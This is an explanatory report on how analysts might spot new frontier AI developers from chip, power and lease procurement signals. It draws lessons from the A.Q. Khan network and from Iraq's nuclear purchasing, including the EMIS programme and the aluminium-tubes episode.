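# Detecting emerging frontier AI developers from hardware procurement signals

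## What is being detected, and how a purchase becomes evidence

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, a large supply of electricity and skilled staff. An organisation has to buy, rent, build or hire these, and each step can leave a trace, such as an order, a lease, a planning application or a job advertisement. An analyst who collects these traces, known as procurement signals, may learn of a new training effort months before its first model appears. Governments have long used orders for unusual goods to infer the existence of secret weapons programmes. A well-known case is the nuclear supply network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan.

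In a typical case, an organisation that nobody in the field has heard of acquires several thousand AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs). It might plan to train a frontier model. It might also plan to rent the chips out by the hour, run other companies' models for paying customers, simulate the weather, or pass the chips on to a buyer whom export rules bar the maker from supplying. Whether the organisation will train a frontier model becomes worth asking at roughly this scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI programmes, defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months.

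A purchase is evidence of a frontier effort only to the extent that organisations with such an effort make that purchase more often than organisations without one. The ratio between the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. The ideal item to watch is therefore a choke-point item, which a frontier effort needs, few suppliers make and few other customers want. AI accelerators meet the first two conditions very well. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators depend on (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Much of the difficulty of detection comes from the third condition, because cloud companies, universities, banks and advertising businesses also want accelerators. An order for them therefore resembles an order for a dual-use good, which has ordinary civilian uses as well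 as uses that a government controls.

### A test for the frontier

Anyone who forecasts that an organisation will become a frontier developer needs a way to check the forecast later. Outsiders must be able to run this check without relying on the organisation's own claims.

Legislators have mostly used a fixed amount of computation as the threshold. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, sets it at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computation. This comes close to a legal definition of an emerging developer, but outsiders cannot observe what a developer intends. The drafters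 seem to have recognized this problem, since they require California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definition each year, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act applies and whether other parties can verify the answer. The act's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a new entrant will rarely have.

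A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as computation gets cheaper and more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from similar work that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

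Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers train strong models with less compute than the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, read the disclosure as bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is fair, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would still miss the models that advanced the frontier with less.

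Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast of how many models will meet it stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A moving threshold stays useful for longer than a fixed one, but it still depends on figures that laboratories usually keep secret, and an unusually efficient laboratory could fall below it while having one of the best models in the world. The test therefore needs a second criterion based on capability.

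Putting the two together, an organisation is a frontier developer if it has trained a general-purpose model that does either of the following:

- performs, on broad capability tests, no more than about a year behind the best models of the time;
- used at least a tenth of the computation of the largest known training run.

An emerging developer has begun, or is about to begin, an effort to train such a model and has not yet released one.

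The choice of a one-year margin matters because the think tank IFP puts Chinese models around eight months behind the frontier. A six-month margin would exclude nearly every Chinese developer, while a one-year margin includes the leading ones. Finer measures exist, such as pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text before its later training), which helps laboratories forecast a model's strength. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that laboratories rarely share such data and that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Outsiders will mostly have to rely on benchmark scores.

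Some organisations will make a serious attempt but run out of money or talent and never produce a model that passes. An analyst who flagged such an organisation correctly identified the effort but not its result, so a good record has separate entries for each.

### Three kinds of entrant

Some new AI developers announce themselves publicly, so finding them doesn't require satellite photographs. Mirendil, a San Francisco laboratory whose chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, formerly co-led a team at Google DeepMind, launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion in November, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Its backers include Nvidia and Google. It is unclear whether a company like this will reach the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10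 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Mirendil's two rounds together come to about an eighth of that. The comparison gives a rough idea of the gap, though it is a little unfair because Anthropic also has to serve many customers.

Other entrants are established firms that start training frontier models. A social network or cloud company may have owned tens of thousands of accelerators for years, to rank posts or to rent out, before it decides to build such a model. A new chip order from such a firm shows very little, because the change is in how the firm uses its chips. Better clues are whom it hires and whether it gathers its hardware into one large cluster.

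The hardest entrants to find are states and sanctioned companies that conceal their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets separately from intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones. Monitoring a known target starts with a familiar organisation, while finding an unknown one starts with unexplained chips or a rumour. Purchase records may still help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects that classified government programmes, too, will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point in the supply chain. That is a reasonable guess about past purchases, but a weaker one about a state that knows somebody will check the sales records.

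A developer can be well known while its hardware is hard to find. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, openly trains the Kimi models. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 through cloud services that used Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, an analyst who looked only for chips arriving in China would have missed that hardware.

### What an effort has to obtain, and when it shows

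Every entrant needs much the same things. They appear below in the usual order for an organisation that builds its own data centre, with rough timings.

| What it needs | Trace | When the trace tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Departures from other laboratories, job postings, funding news | At the start, then throughout |
| A site and power | Land deals, building permits, requests for a grid connection | Often a year or more before the chips run |
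| Chips | Orders, sales and customs records, deliveries | From months before installation |
| Cooling | Chillers and cooling towers, visible from above | During construction |
| Rented capacity, in place of the three rows above | Announcements and filings by the landlord | At signing, much later, or never |

Power has the longest and least flexible schedule. A new transmission line in the United States takes roughly a decade to plan and build, according to a Department of Energy review that IFP cites. Newcomers won't wait that long, so they look for sites that already have a grid connection, bring their own generators, or rent.

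Renting disrupts the sequence the most. The tenant needs no land, permit or chillers of its own, and any physical trace is in the landlord's name. Landlords sometimes publicize the deal because a famous customer is good advertising. When the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD chips over six years, the deal became public immediately, as Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). A customer that wanted privacy could ask the landlord not to disclose the deal, and the building would look the same from the air.

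After the last row of the table comes a quiet stretch. The chips are running, and the model may be months away.

### Who watches, and why

Chip makers see the orders first. They have a commercial interest in knowing their customers and a legal interest in not supplying forbidden buyers. Export-control agencies come next. In the United States, this is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which worries mainly about diversion, the movement of controlled goods from the declared buyer or place to another. IFP wants BIS to ensure that chip makers know who their customers are, and to collect that information in a registry of AI chips.

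Intelligence services care about foreign capabilities, and they can combine intercepted messages and human sources with satellite images. IFP compares the task it proposes for them to tracking fissile material. Cloud firms know who rents from them and, at least roughly, how much those customers use. But of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would have compute providers verify their customers' identity.

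Journalists and open-source researchers work in public. Journalists report funding rounds and leases because readers and investors want the news, and open-source researchers compile such information into datasets. Epoch AI, for example, publishes estimates of who holds the world's AI chips and how much computing power the leading developers rent or use. It also keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites an interview with a satellite imagery specialist, who said that outsiders can follow the growth of very large data centres through commercial satellite images and chip procurement announcements.

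Public efforts to trace AI chips have identified owners more often than locations. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the company that owns them, but identified the facilities that house only 15%. The second figure would rise with more effort, since Epoch AI looked only for large and visible sites. Still, the gap fits Scher and Thiergart's advice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) to track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. They add that developers may learn to spread one training run over many buildings, which would make any single building weaker evidence.

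Those best placed to observe hardware purchases mostly publish the least about them. A chip maker may know about an order a year before an outside researcher does and have strong reasons to keep it confidential.

### Errors, base rates and lead time

Suppose a grocery clerk wants to guess which of the shop's 1,000 customers will open a bakery within the year. Ten of them will. The clerk watches for people who buy flour in 20-kilogram sacks. Eight of the ten future bakers do, but so do 40 of the other 990 customers, because they run pizzerias or school kitchens or have large families.

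Those 40 are false positives, alarms about customers who weren't planning a bakery. The two bakers who never bought a sack are false negatives. Perhaps one went to a wholesaler in the next town and the other sent a cousin. The clerk caught 80% of the bakers, but only 8 of the 48 alarms, or one in six, were right. This is because the base rate, the share of all customers who are planning a bakery, is only 1%. If 100 of the 1,000 customers were planning bakeries and each group bought flour at the same rate as before, about two in three alarms would be right, even though a sack of flour would be no better a clue.

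Most large chip buyers are not emerging frontier developers. Of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners outside China. If those chips were divided into clusters of 10,000, there would be more than 300 clusters. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold covers perhaps 15 models a year, and several of those will come from the same few laboratories. A rule that flagged every cluster of 10,000 chips would therefore produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

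How much a false alarm matters depends on who is using the evidence. A journalist who prints one has to run a correction, whereas an export-control agency that acts on one may block an honest company's business. An intelligence service worried about a hidden military programme might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real one.

Lead time is the interval between the first usable signal and the first frontier model. A customs entry that nobody reads until after the model's release gives no lead time. Waiting for more evidence makes an analyst more certain but shortens the lead time. Epoch AI encountered this tradeoff when it set out to list every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It began with developers known to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and ByteDance, and exhaustively reviewed their recent releases. To find lesser-known laboratories, it searched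 benchmark results for scores as good as those of models already known to exceed the threshold. This search could catch a developer whose chips nobody had counted, but only after the model was finished.

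## What the A.Q. Khan network's purchases revealed and what analysts missed

Pakistan began buying uranium enrichment parts in Europe in 1975, with the help of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who was then working in the Dutch centrifuge industry. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Several governments have since released files on the case, so analysts can now compare what officials learned from his orders at the time with what he was doing.

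### What a centrifuge plant needs

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs in concentrated form. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning a uranium gas inside a thin tube, called the rotor, so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant connects thousands of them. Pakistan's first model, the P1, had an aluminium rotor. Its successor, the P2, had a rotor made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy that let it spin faster. The rotor turns in a vacuum, which requires good pumps and valves. Its motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains supplies, so it runs off an inverter, also called a frequency changer.

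Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), count roughly a hundred different components in each centrifuge. Most would not have made a customs officer suspicious. Maraging steel tubes, high-frequency inverters, vacuum equipment and finely machined parts were the programme's closest equivalent to choke-point items. They all had civilian uses, but they stood out more because a country with little advanced industry had few reasons to order them together, or by the thousand.

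### Early purchases in the Netherlands and Britain

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did work for Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a history from Norway's defence research institute, reports that he had unsupervised access to secret centrifuge designs for 16 days while he translated them. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. Pakistan began buying components from Urenco's Dutch suppliers in August 1975. Khan left for Pakistan that December, probably with centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

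British officials learned almost at once of one Pakistani enquiry, about inverters, to Emerson, an American-owned manufacturer in Swindon. BNFL, Britain's nuclear fuel company, had a minute on it by 4 September 1975, and Dutch officials noted it in October, on the sidelines of a Urenco security meeting. Nobody proposed further action. A later letter from the Department of Energy, summarized in an online archive of British government papers as *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), gives three reasons: the inverter model was unclassified, so there was no reason to suspect a leak from the Netherlands; inverters had many uses outside the nuclear field; and Pakistan did not count as a "sensitive" country.

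That was a fairly reasonable judgement given what those officials had in front of them, since a dual-use good and a low base rate make for weak evidence. But they did not know about Khan. That same October, FDO moved him away from enrichment work because the Dutch authorities insisted on it, after he had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a Swiss trade show. His colleague Frits Veerman, a technical photographer whom Khan had asked for pictures of centrifuges, says he also warned his superiors. An enquiry from Pakistan about inverters would have looked much more suspicious to officials who knew that a suspected Pakistani spy had been working in a centrifuge laboratory.

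Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons that the Dutch had reported Khan's apparent breach only long afterwards, although the Treaty of Almelo, which set up the centrifuge partnership, required them to report it. He said he had received no satisfactory explanation. In the same debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc554-71*, 1979), the Labour MP Tam Dalyell argued that British officials would have seen more readily why Pakistan wanted inverters if they had heard about Khan earlier. He was probably right, but it is harder to say whether they would also have stopped the sale, since the law gave them no power to do so.

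Dutch officials ran into the same legal gap over steel. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague to Washington, reports that Van Doorne Transmissie supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes in 1976. A Dutch government report to parliament had put the number at 6,500. The order came through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn. The economics ministry said it had warned the firm, orally and in writing, to stop, but the firm carried on. Breivik and Toft describe the tubes as unfinished rotors of maraging steel and attribute them to two Dutch companies. They note that the authorities had no specific export ban to invoke.

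According to Van Doorne, the exports ended after customs officers in Amsterdam found that the papers for one shipment did not match what was in the crates. The company's manager still insisted that the exports were "very common tubes" that anyone could order anywhere. The public learned the supplier's name only in September 1980, when a law student in Tilburg published it in the university newspaper.

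### How the inverter orders came to notice

Pakistan obtained inverters from Emerson and then tried to buy more. Accounts differ on when British officials caught on. A *New York Times* report of April 1979, which the same archive summarizes in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), says they discovered the purchase in 1977. National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, says British customs officials detected a pattern of suspicious purchases that led to the discovery of the enrichment programme in 1978. Both dates are compatible with the 1975 minute, because officials knew about an enquiry for years before they knew what it was for.

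The matter became public when Frank Allaun, another Labour MP, asked in July 1978 about inverters that a German company, TEAM, had bought for Pakistan. The energy secretary, Tony Benn, answered in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978) that equipment specially designed for centrifuges had not been under export control at the time. Emerson therefore had no reason to apply for a licence, so there was no application to alert anybody.

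By then Emerson had a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, which it refused to give up. The archive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) mentions that the wording of the specifications suggested a nuclear use. Breivik and Toft go further and say that the specifications suited only enrichment centrifuges. But a paper that the archive summarizes in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) maintains that the patented features of the design were not specific to centrifuges. That paper also warns at length about what a cancellation would cost Emerson, so it deserves some suspicion. In all three descriptions, though, the frequency, quantity and destination together were much more informative than the word "inverter" on an order form.

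Britain changed its export-control order on 19 October 1978, with effect from 9 November, to cover inverters with a multi-phase output between 600 and 2,000 hertz (cycles per second; European mains current runs at 50). In February and March 1979 it added components for inverters and equipment for making centrifuge parts. How much had already left the country is unclear. Allaun put it at a third of the inverters ordered, and the trade minister neither confirmed nor denied the figure in reply (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W*, 1979). The amount may not have mattered much, because Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier contract and engineers who could maintain them, and it soon learned to make its own.

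### Why American analysts were looking elsewhere

American intelligence had worried about a Pakistani bomb since 1974, but it expected a plutonium bomb. A country gets plutonium by running a reactor and then chemically separating the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Pakistan had openly ordered such a plant from a French firm, and Washington concentrated on getting the sale cancelled. An estimate of December 1975 gave 1978 as the earliest year for a Pakistani device, provided that Pakistan had access to a reprocessing plant. Pakistan still had no reprocessing plant in 1978, and it had not built a bomb.

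In their August 1974 estimate, the analysts allowed that a country might build a secret centrifuge plant, but called it "highly unlikely" that one could do so without the United States getting some indications. Indications did turn up, in Swindon and Tilburg, within about two years. As the National Security Archive points out, the analysts did not discuss the possibility that indications might come too late, and they probably assumed that a poor country could not assemble a plant from dual-use goods. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) shows that, contrary to this assumption, the US Atomic Energy Commission had earlier warned that a secret centrifuge plant would "not be too difficult" to build.

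Once American analysts were looking at the right purchases, their forecasts became much better. In January 1979 they judged that Pakistan might soon have all the essential components of a centrifuge plant, and that it could test a weapon with enriched uranium by 1983, or more likely 1984. Breivik and Toft date the full operation of the plant, at Kahuta, to 1984, and say it is widely agreed that Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium on a large scale from the mid-1980s. Purchases were a good guide to when Pakistan could build a weapon, but a poor one to when its leaders would choose to test it. They first did so in 1998, in response to India's tests.

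### Lists, licences, suppliers and insiders

From late 1978 British and American officials hunted for further orders, and the methods they used then are still the main ones.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 15 exporting states, had a "trigger list" of goods that its members would export only under international safeguards. The list covered specifically nuclear equipment and left out dual-use goods such as inverters. Drawing on declassified cables, the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* recounts that in November 1978 Britain told other members this was a "potentially serious loophole" and asked them to follow its ban. A control list can block sales, and it also produces information because exporters of listed goods have to apply for a licence and state the item, quantity, buyer and purpose.

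To get around export controls, Khan's network gave false end users and ordered goods just below the listed specifications or in amounts just under the level that required a licence. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that every member should have a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials refuse an unlisted item if they suspect it is meant for a weapons programme. But officials have no application to review unless the exporter comes forward or somebody tips them off. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020) also found in *Illicit Trade Networks* that some 120 of the 200 countries and territories they assessed had no export controls in any general sense.

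Suppliers often know more than the licensing office, because they see the specification first and can ask the customer about it. In 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about a possible new Pakistani order. According to the archive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023), the company was willing to fill it but understood how bad this would look if it became known. It had already lost money on a contract with Weargate, a Swansea firm that Dalyell called a dummy company, meaning a front. Emerson came forward after two years of press reports and questions in Parliament. Nobody had yet named Van Doorne in public when it ignored its own government's warnings.

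Each government saw only its own part of Pakistan's purchases, which the British described as "piecemeal". Recognising that they were for a plant required combining this information. Britain listed other countries that could make inverters, to keep Pakistan from taking its order elsewhere. The United States sent a first formal request to 12 governments on 4 November 1978 and roughly 300 more requests over the next three years. The officials who drafted them were in daily contact with the intelligence agencies. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed that these efforts had delayed the enrichment programme by two years, but it was judging its own work, and its list of successes includes a French sale of centrifuge bellows that it stopped only after 1,000 had gone through.

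The comparison was also incomplete for decades. As late as 2005, according to Albright and Hinderstein, members of the suppliers' group told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved. An analyst could therefore learn what a country had failed to get without knowing what it had obtained.

An insider can explain what the goods are for, which an order form rarely shows. In 1978, two French engineers at the unfinished reprocessing plant kept the French government informed about it. Veerman volunteered information from inside FDO, but by his own account nobody wanted to hear it. By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated Khan's network.

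Monitoring a suspect can also become a reason not to arrest him. According to Breivik and Toft, American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan in the 1970s so that they could keep monitoring him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said much the same about 1975 and 1986 in Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). The record can neither confirm nor refute these accounts. In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, an MP complained that the justice minister had first cited the files as showing no American influence, then said months later that the criminal file no longer existed.

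### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s, Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence services reportedly noticed this but could not explain it. In hindsight, the over-ordering is the clearest purchasing signal of the affair, because the surplus was for export. Other hints followed. The table draws on Breivik and Toft and on Albright and Hinderstein.

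| When | Hint | What came of it then |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Khan and his colleagues publish details of maraging-steel centrifuges | Western states disliked the disclosures |
| 1990 | Pakistan's army chief reportedly tells a Pentagon official that Pakistan may share its technology with Iran | Little follow-up; the general denies having said it |
| Early 1990s | Intelligence agencies suspect Pakistani help for Iran's centrifuges | Too little proof to win political support for action |
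| Mid-1990s | Inspectors find an offer that Khan made to Iraq in 1990 | Iraq said that it had received nothing |
| November 2000 | Khan's laboratory hands out brochures for nuclear goods at a Karachi arms fair | Pakistani intelligence called the brochures fakes |

A table like this makes the analysts look worse than they were because it leaves out all the other information they had to review. Two officials also give conflicting accounts of the 1990 remark. Still, there were enough hints to ask why the selling network stayed hidden for so long when the buying network was notorious.

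Analysts missed the change partly because Khan's purchases for export looked like his purchases for Pakistan. He used the same suppliers and middlemen for both, and investigators already knew most of these people from cases in the 1980s. Each new order seemed to confirm the common belief that he was buying for Pakistan. Even the doubled quantities could plausibly have been for domestic use, since the centrifuges at Kahuta kept breaking down and needed replacing. To recognize a surplus, an analyst would have needed a decent estimate of how many parts the plant was using up.

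Politics made it easier for the United States not to ask questions about Pakistan's nuclear programme. It had cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of the enrichment work. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as an ally and waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that the United States too often put other priorities ahead of exposing Khan.

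In later years, Khan increasingly acted as a broker whose goods did not have to pass through Pakistan, so anyone watching Pakistan's imports would have seen very little of the trade. Workshops in several countries each made a few kinds of part, typically from imported materials, and shipped them to Dubai under false papers for repackaging. Two of those countries, Turkey and South Africa, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so firms there could import from other members with hardly any checks.

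Outsiders learned the dates and quantities much later. Iran received its first centrifuge help in 1987. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who organized the network's affairs in Dubai, told Malaysian police that he had arranged to ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 for about $3 million. Iran's purchases in the mid-1990s included 500 P1 centrifuges, which Albright and Hinderstein estimate could have made about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year.

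### The *BBC China*

Libya later told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges, which at a hundred parts each comes to about a million components. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 aluminium parts with Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a company in Malaysia. Its employees told the police that they had thought the parts were for the gas industry in Dubai, but American officials reportedly doubt this. Albright and Hinderstein attribute 15% of all the components meant for Libya to SCOPE. The contract covers only 2.5% of a million parts, so either there were further orders or the two figures count different things.

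In October 2003 American intelligence tracked a shipment of SCOPE's centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Dubai, where it was repackaged and loaded onto the German-owned freighter *BBC China*. Searchers found these parts in an Italian port but missed many Turkish-made centrifuge parts on the same ship. Those went on to Libya, which later handed them over. The searchers missed them because the United States and its allies knew about SCOPE's crates but apparently not about the other supplier's.

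### Early signals, late signals and proof

The earliest usable procurement signal was the enquiry to Emerson, which reached British officials about nine years before Kahuta was fully operational. Governments took roughly three years to understand what it meant. The tubes from Tilburg came soon after the enquiry and pointed more clearly to centrifuges, but the Dutch had no law that allowed them to act. By January 1979, when the American ambassador apparently confronted Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, with satellite photographs of Kahuta, the purchases had already revealed the programme. Pakistan continued to describe its intentions as peaceful, and only its 1998 nuclear tests settled the question.

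The doubled orders of the mid-1980s came at least as early as any sale that investigators have since established. If analysts had read them correctly, the orders could have warned them that the network was selling well over a decade before the *BBC China* sailed. The seizure of the ship's cargo showed that somebody was supplying Libya with centrifuge parts, but it did not by itself show how large the order was or who was behind it.

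Libya, the customer, supplied most of that evidence. After the seizure added to existing pressure, it gave up its weapons programme and opened its stores and papers to the IAEA and the United States. Inspectors found parts from at least half a dozen workshops, manufacturing instructions, and designs for a nuclear weapon with handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese experts. In early 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, used this evidence to warn Pakistan's president that the United States was about to go public. Khan was soon taken into custody and confessed that February. Pakistan pardoned him and never let foreign investigators question him in person.

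## How often purchasing patterns misled nuclear analysts

Officials who tracked Khan's purchases eventually drew the right conclusion from them, but other purchases have misled analysts. In the 1980s analysts missed an enormous Iraqi enrichment programme, and in 2002 most American intelligence agencies inferred an Iraqi programme that did not exist. Analysts correctly inferred a North Korean programme, but some experts doubted it until the North Koreans showed it to visitors.

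### Iraq's magnets

Iraq's main route to a bomb in the 1980s was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method that had supplied uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. In EMIS, a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The process is slow and uses a lot of electricity, and most specialists thought no country would choose it.

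Iraq chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) on the advice of Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led its weapons programme. According to exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* (2003), most of the information was public, Iraqi industry could handle the equipment, and the main items were on no supplier's nuclear export control list. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, who had both served on the international inspection teams in Iraq, adds that Iraq also considered gaseous diffusion but rejected it partly because the purchases might attract attention. Export controls had therefore helped steer Iraq towards goods that were not being monitored.

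| Item | What Iraq bought abroad | How the order avoided suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Soft iron for magnets | Over 5,600 tonnes, from six European companies | Foundries supplied rough pieces, which Iraq machined to their final shape |
| High-voltage power supplies | About 40, from seven companies; the main plant needed almost 1,500 | Iraq placed small orders with cover stories, then copied some of the units |
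| Hollow copper conductors | About 800 tonnes, from one Finnish company | The Iraqis worried about this order, but the company apparently never questioned it |
| Graphite | Supplies from French and British companies | Iraq accepted the grade just below the one that required a permit |

Each order had an innocent explanation. In December 1988 an Iraqi government purchasing office agreed to buy six power supplies from the American company Universal Voltronics. An official letter stated that they were for radio-frequency heating and for testing components, and their general specifications were consistent with those uses. Five of the six also had the stable voltage that EMIS requires, but only someone who already suspected EMIS would have recognized the significance of that.

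The Yugoslav firm that built the main plant, at Tarmiya, thought it was building workshops for heavy military equipment. Its staff noticed that the Iraqi supervisor kept needing advice from somebody else, and concluded that another company, probably a Western European one, was supplying the technology. They were right that the supervisor was a front, but he was working for Iraq's own nuclear programme.

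Suppliers who guessed the purpose of a purchase did not necessarily help analysts. In *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Albright (2001) describes talks in 1987 between Iraq and two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, about a metal foundry. Iraq claimed the foundry was for tungsten but planned to make uranium bomb components in it. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, recalled that the companies openly admitted knowing the purpose and helped devise cover stories. Iraq eventually declined their $120 million bid.

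The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) reports that in November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Their reason was that they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* shows that the Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, so the American government did have records of Iraqi purchases. But goods that needed no licence would not have appeared in those records.

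Analysts learned of Tarmiya's importance by accident. During the 1991 Gulf War, they thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. After the war, a defector described a huge EMIS project, and inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying away the evidence. Eight of the 70 separators planned for the plant's first stage had been running.

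Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have raised questions. The quantity of iron probably should have, but somebody would have had to add up the orders from six companies and think of EMIS, which experts had dismissed without considering how modern electronics could improve it. The physicist André Gsponer, an outsider, writes in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use EMIS, two years before the date usually given for Iraq's decision.

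### The aluminium tubes

American analysts had missed Iraq's EMIS programme, and for years after its discovery they worried about missing another. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. They obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas.

The CIA concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were most likely rotors for gas centrifuges. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy. Most other agencies sided with the CIA, and in October 2002, five months before the invasion, they described the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme. After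 the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq's centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

All the agencies had agreed that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took that as sufficient evidence that they were meant for one. But Iraq's rocket makers wanted such tubes whether or not the country had a centrifuge programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rocket makers had a 50% chance of ordering them in a given year, and that a centrifuge programme would have an independent 10% chance of ordering the same tubes. The chance of seeing an order would then be 50% without a centrifuge programme and 55% with one. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an analyst who thought there was a 50% chance that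 the programme existed should have moved to about 52% after seeing an order.

The WMD Commission's harshest criticism is that analysts hardly examined the rocket explanation. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was responsible for expertise on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely". Yet the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, which the Department of Energy had published in August 2001. The tubes matched those dimensions exactly, including wall thickness. At least fourteen countries had made rockets from the same alloy, and Iraq had declared its own use of the alloy to the IAEA in 1996.

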